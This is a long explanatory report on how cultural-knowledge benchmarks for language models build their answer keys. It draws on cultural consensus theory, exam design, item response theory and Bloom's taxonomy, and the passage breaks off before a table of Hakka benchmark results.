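With three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33 per cent. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories.

Giving the rule makes the answer key much easier to defend. Even someone who thinks few Indians still care about the rule against eating with the left hand can agree that Sarah has broken it. But the question then no longer tests knowledge of India. The 95.6 per cent score on stories from all over the world came from two Indian graduate students, who needed only to read carefully. If the model gets only the country's name, the question does test cultural knowledge, but the key again depends on a claim about what Indians think.

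The "neutral" label is the hardest to defend. The team wrote these stories using norms from a different part of the world. In one story set in Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who turns up unexpectedly. The correct answer in the key is "neutral". This makes sense to a reader who sees the rule that comes with the story, because the rule is about complimenting the food and has nothing to do with what Alex did. Without that rule, many readers would say that sharing was acceptable.

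Even when given the rule, five of the better models averaged 42 per cent on neutral stories, while people scored 98 per cent. Rao and colleagues suspect that the causes are overconfidence and a tendency to agree. That seems a fair explanation when the models have the rule, but without it, some of their errors may be reasonable answers that the answer key does not allow.

### Who counts as an expert?

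NormAd's answer key depends on the experts consulted for the Cultural Atlas. The Atlas's compilers interview members of each community, with translators where necessary. Community experts, religious leaders and academic researchers then check the entries. An expert here is someone with a recognised position in a community or a university.

Such people can often explain the reasons for a custom, which a vote does not reveal. But they may describe how people ought to behave rather than how they do, and a religious leader may have a stake in the answer. Rao and colleagues concede that the Atlas captures only the dominant narrative in each country. It is meant to inform the Australian public about other cultures, so it probably favours customs that outsiders notice.

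Rao and colleagues also paid crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India to check 300 stories covering all 75 countries, and the workers endorsed 84.2 per cent of what they checked. However, they were mainly comparing the stories and rules with the Atlas's text, so they could not confirm that the Atlas itself was right about a country such as Egypt.

Other benchmarks rely on different authorities. INCLUDE relies on the examiners who set local exams, and ArabCulture relies on two long-term residents of each country. In each case, the researchers decide in advance whose judgment determines the correct answer.

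### Recovering the key from agreement

Anthropologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A fieldworker in a new place does not know the right answers or which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed in *Culture as Consensus* that agreement among the informants can reveal both. Researchers call this approach cultural consensus theory.

Cultural consensus analysis is based on the idea that people who know a subject agree on the answers more often than people who are guessing. Tennis players, for example, will agree about the rules of tennis more often than people who have never played. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

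The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally likely to know the answer to any question. The third assumption means that all the questions are equally hard, which is rarely true, but Romney and colleagues found that the method still works when difficulty varies somewhat. A person's competence, D, is the probability that they know an answer. If they don't know it, they guess among L options, so their overall probability of being right is D + (1 − D)/L.

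Two informants with competence D1 and D2 can give the same answer in several ways. Suppose D1 is 0.8, D2 is 0.6, and each question has four options:

- Both know the answer: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- The stronger informant knows it and the weaker one guesses it: 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.08.
- The weaker informant knows it and the stronger one guesses it: 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.03.
- Neither knows it, but they make the same guess: 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.02.

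The total is 0.61, so these two should agree on 61 per cent of the questions. In general, the four terms add up to:

Expected agreement = D1·D2 + (1 − D1·D2)/L

A researcher observes how often informants agree and works backwards to their competences. An agreement rate of 61 per cent between two informants implies that D1·D2 is 0.48, but many pairs of numbers have that product. If a third informant agrees with the first on 55 per cent of the questions and with the second on 47.5 per cent, the other two products are 0.40 and 0.30, and only competences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 fit all three. Real data never fit perfectly, so with more informants the researcher looks for the competences that come closest to matching the agreement rates of all the pairs.

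The final step is to estimate the answer key, giving more weight to more competent informants. Suppose two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.2 disagree about whether a statement is true. A simple vote would be tied, but under the theory, the more competent informant's answer has about an 86 per cent chance of being right.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answer key. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It missed one about *Spartacus* because most of the students believed that the star's last name was Burton. With only four students, two strong and two weak, it still recovered 37 answers.

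As that error shows, the method is most useful for common practices and norms, where what people in the group agree on is much closer to what "correct" means. Agreement about a documented fact is only evidence, since people can share a mistake. Even with practices and norms, people can share a false belief about what their neighbours do.

### Is there one shared culture?

The theory can also be used to test whether there should be a single answer key. If the informants come from two groups with different customs, they will agree often within their own group and much less often with members of the other. No set of competences can produce that pattern with a single key, because any two highly competent people should agree with each other.

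Romney and colleagues check for this with factor analysis, which reduces a table of agreement between people to a few underlying patterns, called factors. If everyone shares one key, the first factor should explain most of the table and be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive value on it. For the 41 students, the sizes of the first two factors were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five to one. If the data fail this test, the theory does not apply. The informants may not share a culture on this subject, or the questions may not belong to a single subject.

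This check would be valuable for benchmark builders. BLEnD counts each person's vote equally, and its average agreement of 3.16 out of five doesn't show whether the five people share one culture that some know better than others or come from groups with different customs. In Northern Nigeria, for example, the votes for Eid and Christmas probably reflect two religious communities rather than a gap in anyone's knowledge.

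However, the test can miss a small minority. If one of ten informants follows different customs, the main factor will still dominate, and the method will treat that person as someone who knows little. A researcher who trusts this result will give the least weight to the only member of the minority in the sample.

### The anthropological critique

Some critics doubt that any such key can represent a culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks that they chose by hand and do not claim are representative. They argue that most of the prominent ones treat culture as fixed facts or as attitudes that a survey can capture.

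Anthropologists mostly gave up that view long ago. In the earlier version of the paper, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trace the change through three scholars. Franz Boas rejected lists of traits and wanted to understand each culture through its own history. Clifford Geertz studied the meanings that people attach to everyday acts. Erving Goffman described social life as a performance in which people continually negotiate those meanings.

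One of the main complaints about benchmarks is that they treat each country as a single culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues find this in six benchmarks, including BLEnD. LLM-GLOBE, for instance, uses the Arabic language to represent "Middle Eastern culture". The true number is probably higher, because their count omits NormAd and CulturalBench, which also organise their questions largely by country.

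BLEnD's data show that borders are only sometimes a good guide to cultural differences. Answers from Spain and Mexico were among the most similar of any two places. North and South Koreans, however, speak the same language but live very differently, and GPT-4 often answered questions about the North as if they were about the South. A test that grouped people by language would have hidden this mistake. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can still be a useful category if researchers treat it as one layer among several.

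Another complaint is that the tests hide differences within a country. AlKhamissi and colleagues find 16 benchmarks in which a few annotators, the people who supply or label the answers, represent a whole group. In BLEnD, for example, the five Ethiopian annotators were all men, the five from Assam in India were all women, and all those from Azerbaijan and West Java were under 30. Myung and colleagues warn that a country's annotators sometimes came from the same locality.

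AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that treat disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's answer. They wrongly count NormAd as a benchmark whose answer key comes from majority votes; its labels come from the Atlas. But NormAd allows only one answer per story, so the broader criticism still applies.

Finally, an answer key treats a changing practice as fixed. The usual time for leaving work may have changed in many offices since remote working spread, but models will still get credit for the old answer until someone updates the key. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that treating culture as static may also reinforce stereotypes.

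### What a rough key can detect

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that an imperfect answer key can still expose gross ignorance. When Myung and colleagues had people examine GPT-4's wrong answers, they found that it had invented a famous basketball player for Azerbaijan, an answer that no plausible disagreement among Azerbaijanis would make right. It also sometimes answered questions about Azerbaijan in Turkish, and when asked about food in West Java, it frequently named the same well-known dish, seblak.

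The reply holds up fairly well for large score differences. GPT-4 scored 57 points lower on Ethiopia in Amharic than on the United States in English. Disagreement among the annotators cannot explain this gap, because Ethiopians agreed with each other almost as much as Americans did. The top answer received an average of 3.09 votes from Ethiopians and 3.18 from Americans.

The size of the answer key is a more serious concern. The American key contains an average of 4.38 answers per question and the Ethiopian key only 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. South Korea's key is nearly as short as Ethiopia's, at 2.83 answers, but GPT-4 scored 81 per cent there. Assam has the longest key, at 4.65 answers, yet GPT-4 scored only 49 per cent.

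The reply is much weaker for high scores. A model can pass by giving the most popular answer in each country, even if it has no knowledge of religious minorities, rural areas or older people. The critics mainly worry that developers will mistake this for an understanding of the culture. A rough answer key also becomes less useful as models improve. If two models score 92 and 94 per cent, the difference may come from mistranslated questions or from answers that five people happened not to mention. BLEnD worked well for showing that GPT-4 had little knowledge of Ethiopia, but it would work poorly for choosing between two of today's best models.

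### Accepting several answers, or a distribution

AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disagreement and allow several "ground truths". The simplest way to do this is to accept more than one answer, as BLEnD's short-answer test does. This suits questions about common practice, since any of several answers would help a visitor who asks for one typical street food. But it doesn't show whether a model knows that there are other answers. CulturalBench tries to test this with questions that have several right answers.

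Test-makers could also weight each answer by its share of the votes. Hot dogs would then earn four fifths of a mark and tacos one fifth. This would reward a model for knowing what is typical, but it would penalise true answers about minorities, which is the opposite of what the critics want.

A test can also use the whole distribution of answers as its key. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which people in nine countries named the artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A language model sorted the replies into 11 categories, such as cuisine, customs and architecture, and the share of each category became a country's key. The researchers then had three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic describe each country, with 425 responses per model and country, and compared the category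 shares in these responses with the key.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match tended to be worse in countries culturally further from the United States. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend. All three models made very similar errors, over-emphasising some cultural markers and neglecting social life and values.

There are reasons to be careful with this key. Architecture and physical spaces make up 45 per cent of it on average, compared with 7 per cent for cuisine. That may be partly because the survey question includes the word "artifacts", and partly because the sorting model put temples and shrines under architecture, although many people see them mainly as places of worship. The comparison between people and models may also be uneven, because a person who writes one line mentions only one or two things. A model that writes several paragraphs can touch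 on nearly every category, which spreads its answer more evenly across the categories regardless of what it knows about the country.

*Conceptual Cultural Index* (Ohashi and Iyatomi, 2026) replaces right and wrong with a scale. A language model rates how common a statement is in each of several countries, from 0 to 1. The index is the rating for one country minus the average for the others. "Taking milk out of the refrigerator" should score close to 0 for Japan, because people do it in many countries. The index is useful for sorting questions by how specific they are to a culture. But it would be a risky answer key, since a model that knows little about a country would misjudge how common its customs are.

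For contested values, the only answer key that makes sense is a distribution, because the fact to be known is how opinion divides. A good item would ask the model to describe that division rather than give its own opinion, since models' answers to survey questions can be unstable. But measuring the division takes many respondents. If three out of five people give the same answer, the true share in the population could plausibly be anything from about 15 to 95 per cent. Estimating it to within five points would take nearly 400 people chosen at random. For BLEnD's 500 questions in 16 places, that would mean collecting about three million responses instead of 40,000.

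## How does education test knowledge, including knowledge of other cultures?

Examiners in schools and universities usually decide what to measure before anyone writes a question, and after the exam they use the candidates' answers to find out which questions worked. This process works fairly well for subjects such as medicine, but less well for intercultural competence.

### How examiners build a test

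Ten Brazilian medical schools share a yearly examination that illustrates most of the steps. *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties* (Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues, 2020) analyses the 2018 edition, which 4,596 students took.

Examiners start by defining the construct, which in this case is the knowledge a final-year medical student should have. Students in earlier years sit the same paper, so schools can follow their progress.

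The examiners then draw up a blueprint, a plan of how many items the test will have on each topic. The Brazilian blueprint called for 20 items in each of six fields. The coordinators ordered items from the schools, whose teachers wrote up to ten for each order. Specialists chose 120 of these and stored the rest for later.

A fuller blueprint also sets the kind of thinking that the items should require, usually in a table that crosses topics with cognitive levels. The Brazilian blueprint listed only the fields, but two experts sorted the items by cognitive level for the analysis:

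| Field | Remember or basic understanding | Apply or analyse | Evaluate or synthesise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sciences | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Internal medicine | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Paediatrics | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Surgery | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Public health | 17 | 3 | 0 |

Hamamoto and colleagues think public health has so many low-level items because students of the subject need to know legislation and basic concepts. That may be right, but with a two-way blueprint, the schools would have had to decide in advance whether they wanted that many. A blueprint could also have kept CulturalBench's Italian questions from relying so heavily on food.

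Ideally, examiners try out new items on pupils like those who will sit the real test. They measure each item's difficulty, which is the share of pupils who get it right, and its discrimination, which is how much better strong pupils do on it than weak ones. If weak pupils do better, the item may be misleadingly worded or the answer key may be wrong, and the examiners fix or drop the item.

Even established examinations contain weak items. *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance* covers 173 items from five years of paediatrics examinations. Between 14 and 100 per cent of students answered each item correctly. The correlation between getting an item right and the total score ranged from –0.08 to 0.34, so weaker students were slightly more likely to answer at least one item correctly. In the Brazilian case, the schools removed an obstetrics and gynaecology item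 after the examination because its answers were inconsistent, so the table adds up to only 119 items.

Examiners also have to set a standard, such as a pass mark. They can pass a fixed share of the candidates, but then the pass mark depends on who sits the test that year. In the Angoff method, judges estimate what percentage of borderline candidates would answer each item correctly. The examiners average the estimates for each item and add up the averages to get the pass mark. If the averages for a five-item quiz are 90, 80, 60, 50 and 40 per cent, the pass mark is 3.2 out of 5.

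The judges' estimates are often wrong. Using a simplified version of the method, the Brazilian experts sorted the 119 items into easy, medium and difficult, and were right about 65. They overestimated the difficulty of 41. Judges can also disagree, especially about open questions. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, two panels of six judges used a modified Angoff method. On short-answer questions, agreement was 0.88 in one panel and 0.47 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

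Finally, examiners check reliability, which is how similar candidates' scores would be if they retook the test under slightly different conditions. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when candidates who do well on some items also tend to do well on the others. Peeters, who works on pharmacy education, points out that coefficients like this account for only one source of error, the choice of items. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that two markers would give the same essay the same grade.

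### Item response theory

A score of 70 per cent on an easy paper means less than 70 per cent on a hard one. Item response theory deals with this by placing the ability of candidates and the difficulty of items on a single scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a candidate answers an item correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(–a(θ – b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Examiners usually set the scale so that average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

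Suppose an item about how to address a Japanese section chief has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. A candidate with an ability of 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, because θ – b is zero. For a candidate with an ability of 1.5, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(–1.5)), or about 82 per cent. For one with an ability of –0.5, it is about 18 per cent. If the item's discrimination were only 0.5, the last two candidates would have chances of about 62 and 38 per cent, and the item would be much less useful for telling them apart.

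Examiners often add a third parameter to account for guessing on multiple-choice items. They can also simplify the formula by giving every item the same discrimination, which produces the Rasch model.

Once examiners have estimated these numbers from enough answers, they can compare candidates who took different sets of items. They can also look for differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. But the method helps little with items that nobody has answered yet. Hamamoto and colleagues suggest that examiners could select new items partly by their level in Bloom's taxonomy, because a reader can judge that level before anyone has answered the item.

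### Bloom's taxonomy

Benjamin Bloom, who worked for the University of Chicago's examinations board, wanted universities to save work by sharing exam questions. Sharing them required a common way of describing what each question tested. From 1949, Bloom met about twice a year with a group of measurement specialists, and in 1956 they published the *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*. One of them, David Krathwohl, helped lead the 2001 revision and explains both versions in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002).

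The 1956 taxonomy has six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Bloom's group assumed that the levels form a cumulative hierarchy, so a learner has to master each one before reaching the next. The 2001 version turns the names into verbs, replaces synthesis with "create" and moves it to the top.

Four of the examples below come from Krathwohl's account of a teacher whose class studied Britain's taxes on its American colonies. The examples for "apply" and "analyse" are university biology questions from *Using Assessments to Investigate and Compare the Nature of Learning*.

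| 2001 level | 1956 name | What the learner does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | Retrieves something from memory | Recall what the Stamp Act contained |
| Understand | Comprehension | Works out the meaning of material | Explain how the taxes affected different groups of colonists |
| Apply | Application | Uses a procedure in a given situation | Calculate the chance that a parent with the genes AaBbCc passes on ABC (one in eight) |
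| Analyse | Analysis | Breaks material into parts and sees how they relate | Caterpillars raised on oak flowers look like flowers, and those raised on oak leaves look like twigs. Decide which hypothesis this supports |
| Evaluate | Evaluation (then the top level) | Judges something against criteria | Edit a classmate's editorial about the taxes |
| Create | Synthesis (then the fifth level) | Puts elements together into something new | Write the editorial from a colonist's point of view |

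The revision also added a second dimension. In the 1956 version, "knowledge" covered both the material that students learn and the act of remembering it. The 2001 version separates the two and distinguishes four kinds of knowledge:

- **Factual knowledge** consists of terms and details.
- **Conceptual knowledge** covers categories, principles and theories.
- **Procedural knowledge** is knowing how to do something, and when.
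- **Metacognitive knowledge** is knowledge about thinking, including one's own.

A learning goal has a verb, which gives the level, and a noun, which gives the kind of knowledge. Iowa State University's *Bloom's Revised Taxonomy Model (text-only)* gives an example for each of the 24 combinations of level and kind. Recalling how to perform CPR is remembering procedural knowledge, telling high culture from low culture is analysing conceptual knowledge, and predicting how one will react to culture shock is understanding metacognitive knowledge. Remembering can therefore involve procedures as well as facts, and a test of factual knowledge can also require understanding or analysis.

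Teachers and researchers often use the taxonomy to see what a course or test leaves out. Krathwohl writes that these analyses have almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall, even though educators usually consider the higher levels more important. The study of university science examinations found a similar emphasis in introductory biology and physics. Educators therefore have useful terms for describing higher-order questions, but often include few of them in examinations.

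### Are the higher levels harder?

A level describes how complex the thinking is, not how many people get the answer right. Few people can recall the year a minor treaty took effect, but most can work out from a timetable which bus will get them to work on time. Krathwohl accepts that the levels overlap. Explaining something, which counts as understanding, can take more thought than carrying out a routine procedure, which counts as applying. But he expects the levels to rise in complexity on average.

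The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Ray, Rudolph and Daugherty (2025), in *Bloom's taxonomy in health professions education*, reviewed 24 studies and reported that students did worse on higher-order questions. *Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* used the Rasch model and found that a related taxonomy, which runs from retrieving knowledge to using it, was hierarchical.

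*Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank* reports results from trainee rheumatologists. Only the top level, evaluation, fits the theory well. Trainees averaged 40.5 per cent on evaluation items and 67.7 per cent on knowledge items, but did slightly better on comprehension items, at 71.5 per cent.

In the biology and physics examinations, level and difficulty were not strongly related. In the Brazilian test, final-year students got 29 per cent of the low-level items wrong, 34 per cent of the intermediate ones and 36 per cent of the high-level ones. Difficulty rose with level, as expected, but with only 119 items the differences could be due to chance. The high-level items discriminated better between stronger and weaker students, with an average index of 0.35 compared with 0.28 for the low-level ones.

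Items at higher levels of the taxonomy are probably somewhat harder on average, but an item's level is a poor guide to its difficulty, which also depends on the topic, the wording and how obscure the facts are. Moving up the taxonomy is therefore not a reliable way to make a test harder, and a low score does not prove that a question required complex thinking.

To test whether the hierarchy is cumulative, researchers would need to ask questions at several levels about the same material, then check whether people who fail the lower-level questions ever pass the higher-level ones. An ordinary examination can't show this, because its questions at different levels are usually about different material. According to *Using Assessments to Investigate and Compare the Nature of Learning*, earlier validation research clearly supports the order of the first four levels of the 1956 taxonomy. The order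 of synthesis and evaluation is less certain, partly because examiners write so few questions at those levels.

### Do people agree on an item's level?

The levels are only useful if different people sort the same questions the same way. Coleman (2017), in *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies*, reviewed 21 studies, most of which used some form of Bloom's taxonomy. Coleman concluded that the majority found moderate to good agreement. But often only two or three people did the sorting, and many of the studies left out how agreement was calculated. Coleman also notes that researchers are less likely to publish poor results.

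Some of the results depend heavily on who did the sorting. In a Swedish study from 2009, four assessment experts and four teachers sorted 35 goals for school mathematics. All four experts agreed on the level of 26 per cent of the goals, while all four teachers agreed on 3 per cent. When they repeated the task some months later, the teachers on average gave a quarter of the goals the same level as before, and the experts about half.

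Karpen and Welch (2016), in *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, had 21 pharmacy faculty members sort six questions by level of Bloom's taxonomy. Agreement among them was 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They picked the intended level 46 per cent of the time. Six questions are very few, but they should have been easy to classify because each was written to illustrate a particular level.

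Accuracy rose to 81.8 per cent when Karpen and Welch merged the six levels into three: knowledge, comprehension with application, and all higher levels. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because fewer categories leave less room for error, and Karpen and Welch chose the groups after seeing which mistakes people made. However, *A Multidisciplinary Assessment of Faculty Accuracy and Reliability with Bloom's Taxonomy*, which used 30 questions, found that the same three groups improved accuracy. Three levels therefore seem safer than six, though they give a less detailed description.

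Training and worked examples may also help, although Coleman found no experiments that tested this. Lists of verbs are less dependable, because different lists put the same verb at different levels. A question's level also depends on what the student has already seen. A student who has read about the caterpillar experiment can answer the question from memory, but one who hasn't must analyse the results. A rater who sees only the question can't tell which of these a student will do.

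### Asking people about themselves

Examiners can mark answers about medicine against established knowledge, but intercultural competence also includes attitudes and behaviour. The easiest way to assess these is to ask people about themselves, as the cultural intelligence questionnaire does. *Developing an Intercultural Competence Instrument in Foreign Language Teaching Context* (Chen, 2022) also uses self-report to develop an instrument for Chinese students of Spanish. Statistical checks can show that answers to these questionnaires are consistent, but not that people who say they adapt well actually do.

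### Grading students' work with a rubric

Teachers can also grade what students produce, using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for an open answer. AAC&U's *Intercultural Knowledge and Competence VALUE Rubric*, from an association of American colleges and universities, has six criteria:

- awareness of one's own culture and its biases
- knowledge of other cultures' worldviews
- empathy
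- verbal and nonverbal communication
- curiosity
- openness

Graders rate a piece of work, or a collection of a student's work, from level 1 to level 4 on each criterion. They give a 0 if it doesn't reach level 1.

Some of the descriptions help a grader more than others. The four levels for knowledge of worldviews differ only in whether they call the student's understanding "surface", "partial", "adequate" or "sophisticated", so two graders could easily draw the line between "partial" and "adequate" in different places. The levels for empathy are more concrete. At level 2, students can identify parts of another perspective but always respond from their own, while at level 3 they sometimes use more than one.

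Some of the criteria also describe things that written work can't show directly. To reach the top level for openness, students have to start and develop interactions with people from other cultures. Students can claim in an essay that they do this, but a grader who has only the essay is relying on self-report again.

Only one of the six criteria concerns knowledge of other cultures. A student who knew every fact in a cultural benchmark could still get low marks on the other five.

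### PISA's test of global competence

PISA is an international assessment of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2018, it included global competence for the first time. The OECD defines global competence as the ability to examine local, global and intercultural issues, understand other people's perspectives, interact well across cultures, and act for collective well-being and sustainable development.

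In PISA, the OECD tested knowledge and reasoning with 69 items in 18 units. One of the released units is about refugees at the Olympic Games. The OECD used a questionnaire to cover attitudes and social skills, so it relied on students' reports about themselves for these.

Most school systems in PISA 2018 did not take the global competence test. According to the OECD, 79 countries and economies took part in PISA that year. Latvia's Ministry of Education and Science counts 27 that took the test, only 11 of them OECD members, and 66 that used the questionnaire, so 52 did not take the test and 13 used neither instrument. The participation table in the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) 2018* shows that Australia and Austria used only the questionnaire, and that Belgium used neither. The test results therefore provide little information about most of the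 countries in PISA.

The average score was 474. Singapore's Ministry of Education lists Singapore first with 576, followed by Canada with 554, Hong Kong with 542 and Scotland with 534. Girls outscored boys everywhere except Scotland, where their scores were similar.

It is unclear how much these scores reflect global competence in particular. The OECD observed that countries with good reading results also tended to do well on this test. That could be because good schools teach both, or because students need to read well to answer the questions. Canada did better on global competence than its reading results would suggest, so the test probably measures something besides reading. But students only reason about intercultural situations on a screen, so a high score doesn't show that they handle real ones well.

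### China's national test

Teams from two universities in Wuhan, China, developed the Intercultural Competence Test to cover more of the construct in a single examination. It first ran in May 2023 and takes place twice a year. Gu and Jocuns (2024), in *Comparative Analysis and Pedagogical Implications of the 'SFLEP' Intercultural Competence Contest*, describe it as the country's first large computerised test of its kind. The second round, in November 2023, drew candidates from nearly 300 schools, colleges and universities, as well as some working people.

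Candidates have two hours to answer 83 items, all in English:

| Part | Format | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of Chinese culture | 15 multiple-choice items | 15% |
| Knowledge of foreign cultures | 15 multiple-choice items | 15% |
| Communication skills | 15 multiple-choice items | 20% |
| Cognitive skills, such as interpreting an encounter | 15 multiple-choice items | 5% |
| Awareness | 15 multiple-choice items | 15% |
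| Attitudes | 6 short answers | 15% |
| Case analysis | 2 essays | 15% |

Knowledge of cultures accounts for only 30 per cent of the marks, so the test covers much more than most cultural benchmarks do. But multiple-choice items account for 70 per cent, and the pass mark is 60 per cent. A candidate who gets about 86 per cent of the multiple-choice marks can therefore pass without writing about attitudes or analysing a case. In the short answers on attitudes, candidates may also write what they think the markers want.

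The test comes in three levels, and the syllabus advises candidates to choose one according to their English scores. This should limit the effect of poor English on results, but probably doesn't remove it. According to Gu and Jocuns, an earlier analysis of the elementary level with the Rasch model found high reliability and a single underlying ability. A single ability is a slightly awkward result for a test designed to measure six dimensions. The dimensions may be closely related, or the items may all partly measure how well candidates read English.

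Three years after the launch, Yang and Liu (2026), in *A Validation Study of the Intercultural Competence Test (ICT)*, still described research on the test's validity as limited. Among other things, they set out to study whether the test involves the same thinking as real intercultural encounters.

A related student contest comes closer to such encounters. In the final, teams of three choose a video of a cultural conflict, prepare for 30 minutes, explain what went wrong, propose a solution and answer the judges' questions. This task accounts for 70 per cent of the marks, while multiple-choice questions about culture account for 6 per cent. But the format is hard to use with large numbers of people because judges have to watch every team. A team's score also doesn't show what each member can do.

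The contest also defines good attitudes differently from the American rubric, so a student could do well by one standard and poorly by the other. The contest's criteria include national identity, which covers understanding and complying with the country's political system and core values. Under the American rubric, the highest marks for self-awareness go to students who recognise their own culture's biases and change how they describe themselves as a result.

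## What happened when cultural questions were sorted by Bloom's levels?

Few researchers have sorted questions about a culture by the kind of thinking they require. The fullest attempt covers the Hakka, a Han Chinese people with their own language who are a minority in Taiwan. Without documents to consult, language models did worst at remembering facts about the Hakka, the lowest of Bloom's levels, and about 12 points better on questions labelled "creating", the highest. The most likely reason is that models could answer many of the higher-level questions without knowing much about the Hakka.

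### Earlier uses of the taxonomy

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) claimed that only one earlier study had applied Bloom's taxonomy to cultural or intercultural analysis. The study it cites, *Intercultural Da'wah Taxonomy for a Pluralist Society* (Mohd Sharif and Shamsudin, 2017), is a guide to *da'wah*, the practice of inviting people to Islam, in multi-ethnic Malaysia. It gives advice for each of the six levels of the 1956 taxonomy.

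Under "knowledge", for example, Mohd Sharif and Shamsudin note that non-Muslims in Malaysia often greet people by asking whether they have eaten, and recommend opening a conversation the same way. Under "synthesis", they advise fitting the message to the listener's education, and under "evaluation", they advise examining one's own successes and failings. They used the levels as headings for advice and tested nobody, so their work can't show whether the taxonomy helps measure what someone knows about a culture.

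The claim is also wrong, because other educators had already combined the taxonomy with cultural learning:

- Toyoda (2018), in *Assessment of Higher-Order Thinking Skills Required for Intercultural Learning*, used a rubric to grade the reflective writing of students on a language course. Toyoda concluded that a suitable learning environment improves higher-order thinking, with some exceptions. The article cites the 2001 version of Bloom's taxonomy alongside other work on thinking skills, so it doesn't rest on Bloom alone.
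- Teachers at a Czech university built the taxonomy into an online course on intercultural business communication, as *Utilization of Linguistic Aspects of Bloom's Taxonomy in Blended Learning* (2019) describes. Students rated the new version more highly, but that is a measure of satisfaction and not of learning.
- Donna Ford, an American specialist in gifted education, developed a planning grid for teachers that crosses Bloom's six levels with four ways of bringing multicultural content into lessons. Texas Education Agency's *Gifted cultural education model* presents the current version. In its simplest cell, students know facts about cultural artefacts, events and groups.

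Lee and colleagues also left out their own earlier work. Three of the four had helped write *Benchmarking Cognitive Domains for LLMs* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which already tested language models on Hakka culture at all six levels. They could more easily defend the narrower claim that hardly anyone outside their team had used Bloom's levels to score answers about a particular culture.

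### How the Hakka test was made

Chang and colleagues drew on the Hakka Culture Encyclopedia, which has 2,029 entries in 22 categories and focuses on the Miaoli region of Taiwan, and on material from Taiwan's Ministry of Education. With ChatGPT's help, they drafted three questions per entry at each of Bloom's six levels, 36,522 in all. The final test has 10,158 multiple-choice questions, one at each level for each of 1,693 entries.

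| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Remember | Name the main Hakka settlements in Miaoli County |
| Understand | Say what is distinctive about Hakka cooking |
| Apply | Suggest how modern fashion could use Hakka clothing styles |
| Analyse | Compare Hakka opera with other Han Chinese theatre |
| Evaluate | Assess how the social status of the Hakka in Taiwan has changed |
| Create | Design an art exhibition about Hakka heritage |

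Both papers give examples like these without the four options, so readers can't see what a model had to choose between.

Lee and colleagues used a test of the same size. Experts in Hakka language and culture reviewed the drafts in several rounds, revising ambiguous questions and correcting cultural mistakes. This review is a strength, since ChatGPT could easily have invented a custom. However, Lee and colleagues don't report how many experts took part or how often they agreed on an item's answer or level. Agreement on levels matters because even the pharmacy teachers in Karpen and Welch's study picked the intended level less than half the time.

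Checking the levels is feasible. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) tests whether models that read images can work out what people from different cultures think or feel. Two raters judged whether each item's complexity level was correct, and their agreement was 0.67, compared with 0.25 among the pharmacy teachers. But approving a level is easier than choosing one, so this figure probably overstates how often the raters would have picked the same level independently.

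The two Hakka papers differ slightly on the source material. Lee and colleagues trace the 1,693 entries to the ministry's documents and say that the 36,522 drafts came from them. The earlier paper's account seems more likely, because 36,522 is exactly 18 questions for each of the encyclopedia's 2,029 entries.

The Hakka test is better designed than an ordinary examination in one respect, because it has questions at all six levels about the same entry. Differences in scores between levels therefore can't simply come from the subject.

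### Closed-book and open-book results

Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 closed-book, meaning from memory. They then retested the lowest scorer, Llama, open-book, using a program that searched Hakka reference material for relevant passages. Lee and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three newer models, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the pattern across levels is more interesting than the scores.

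For the open-book test, Lee and colleagues split the reference texts into passages of about 150 tokens. The search program found the 30 passages closest in meaning to the question and passed up to three of them to the model. If these were not enough, the model could open the whole document. It could search only once per question.

The table shows the average accuracy at each level:

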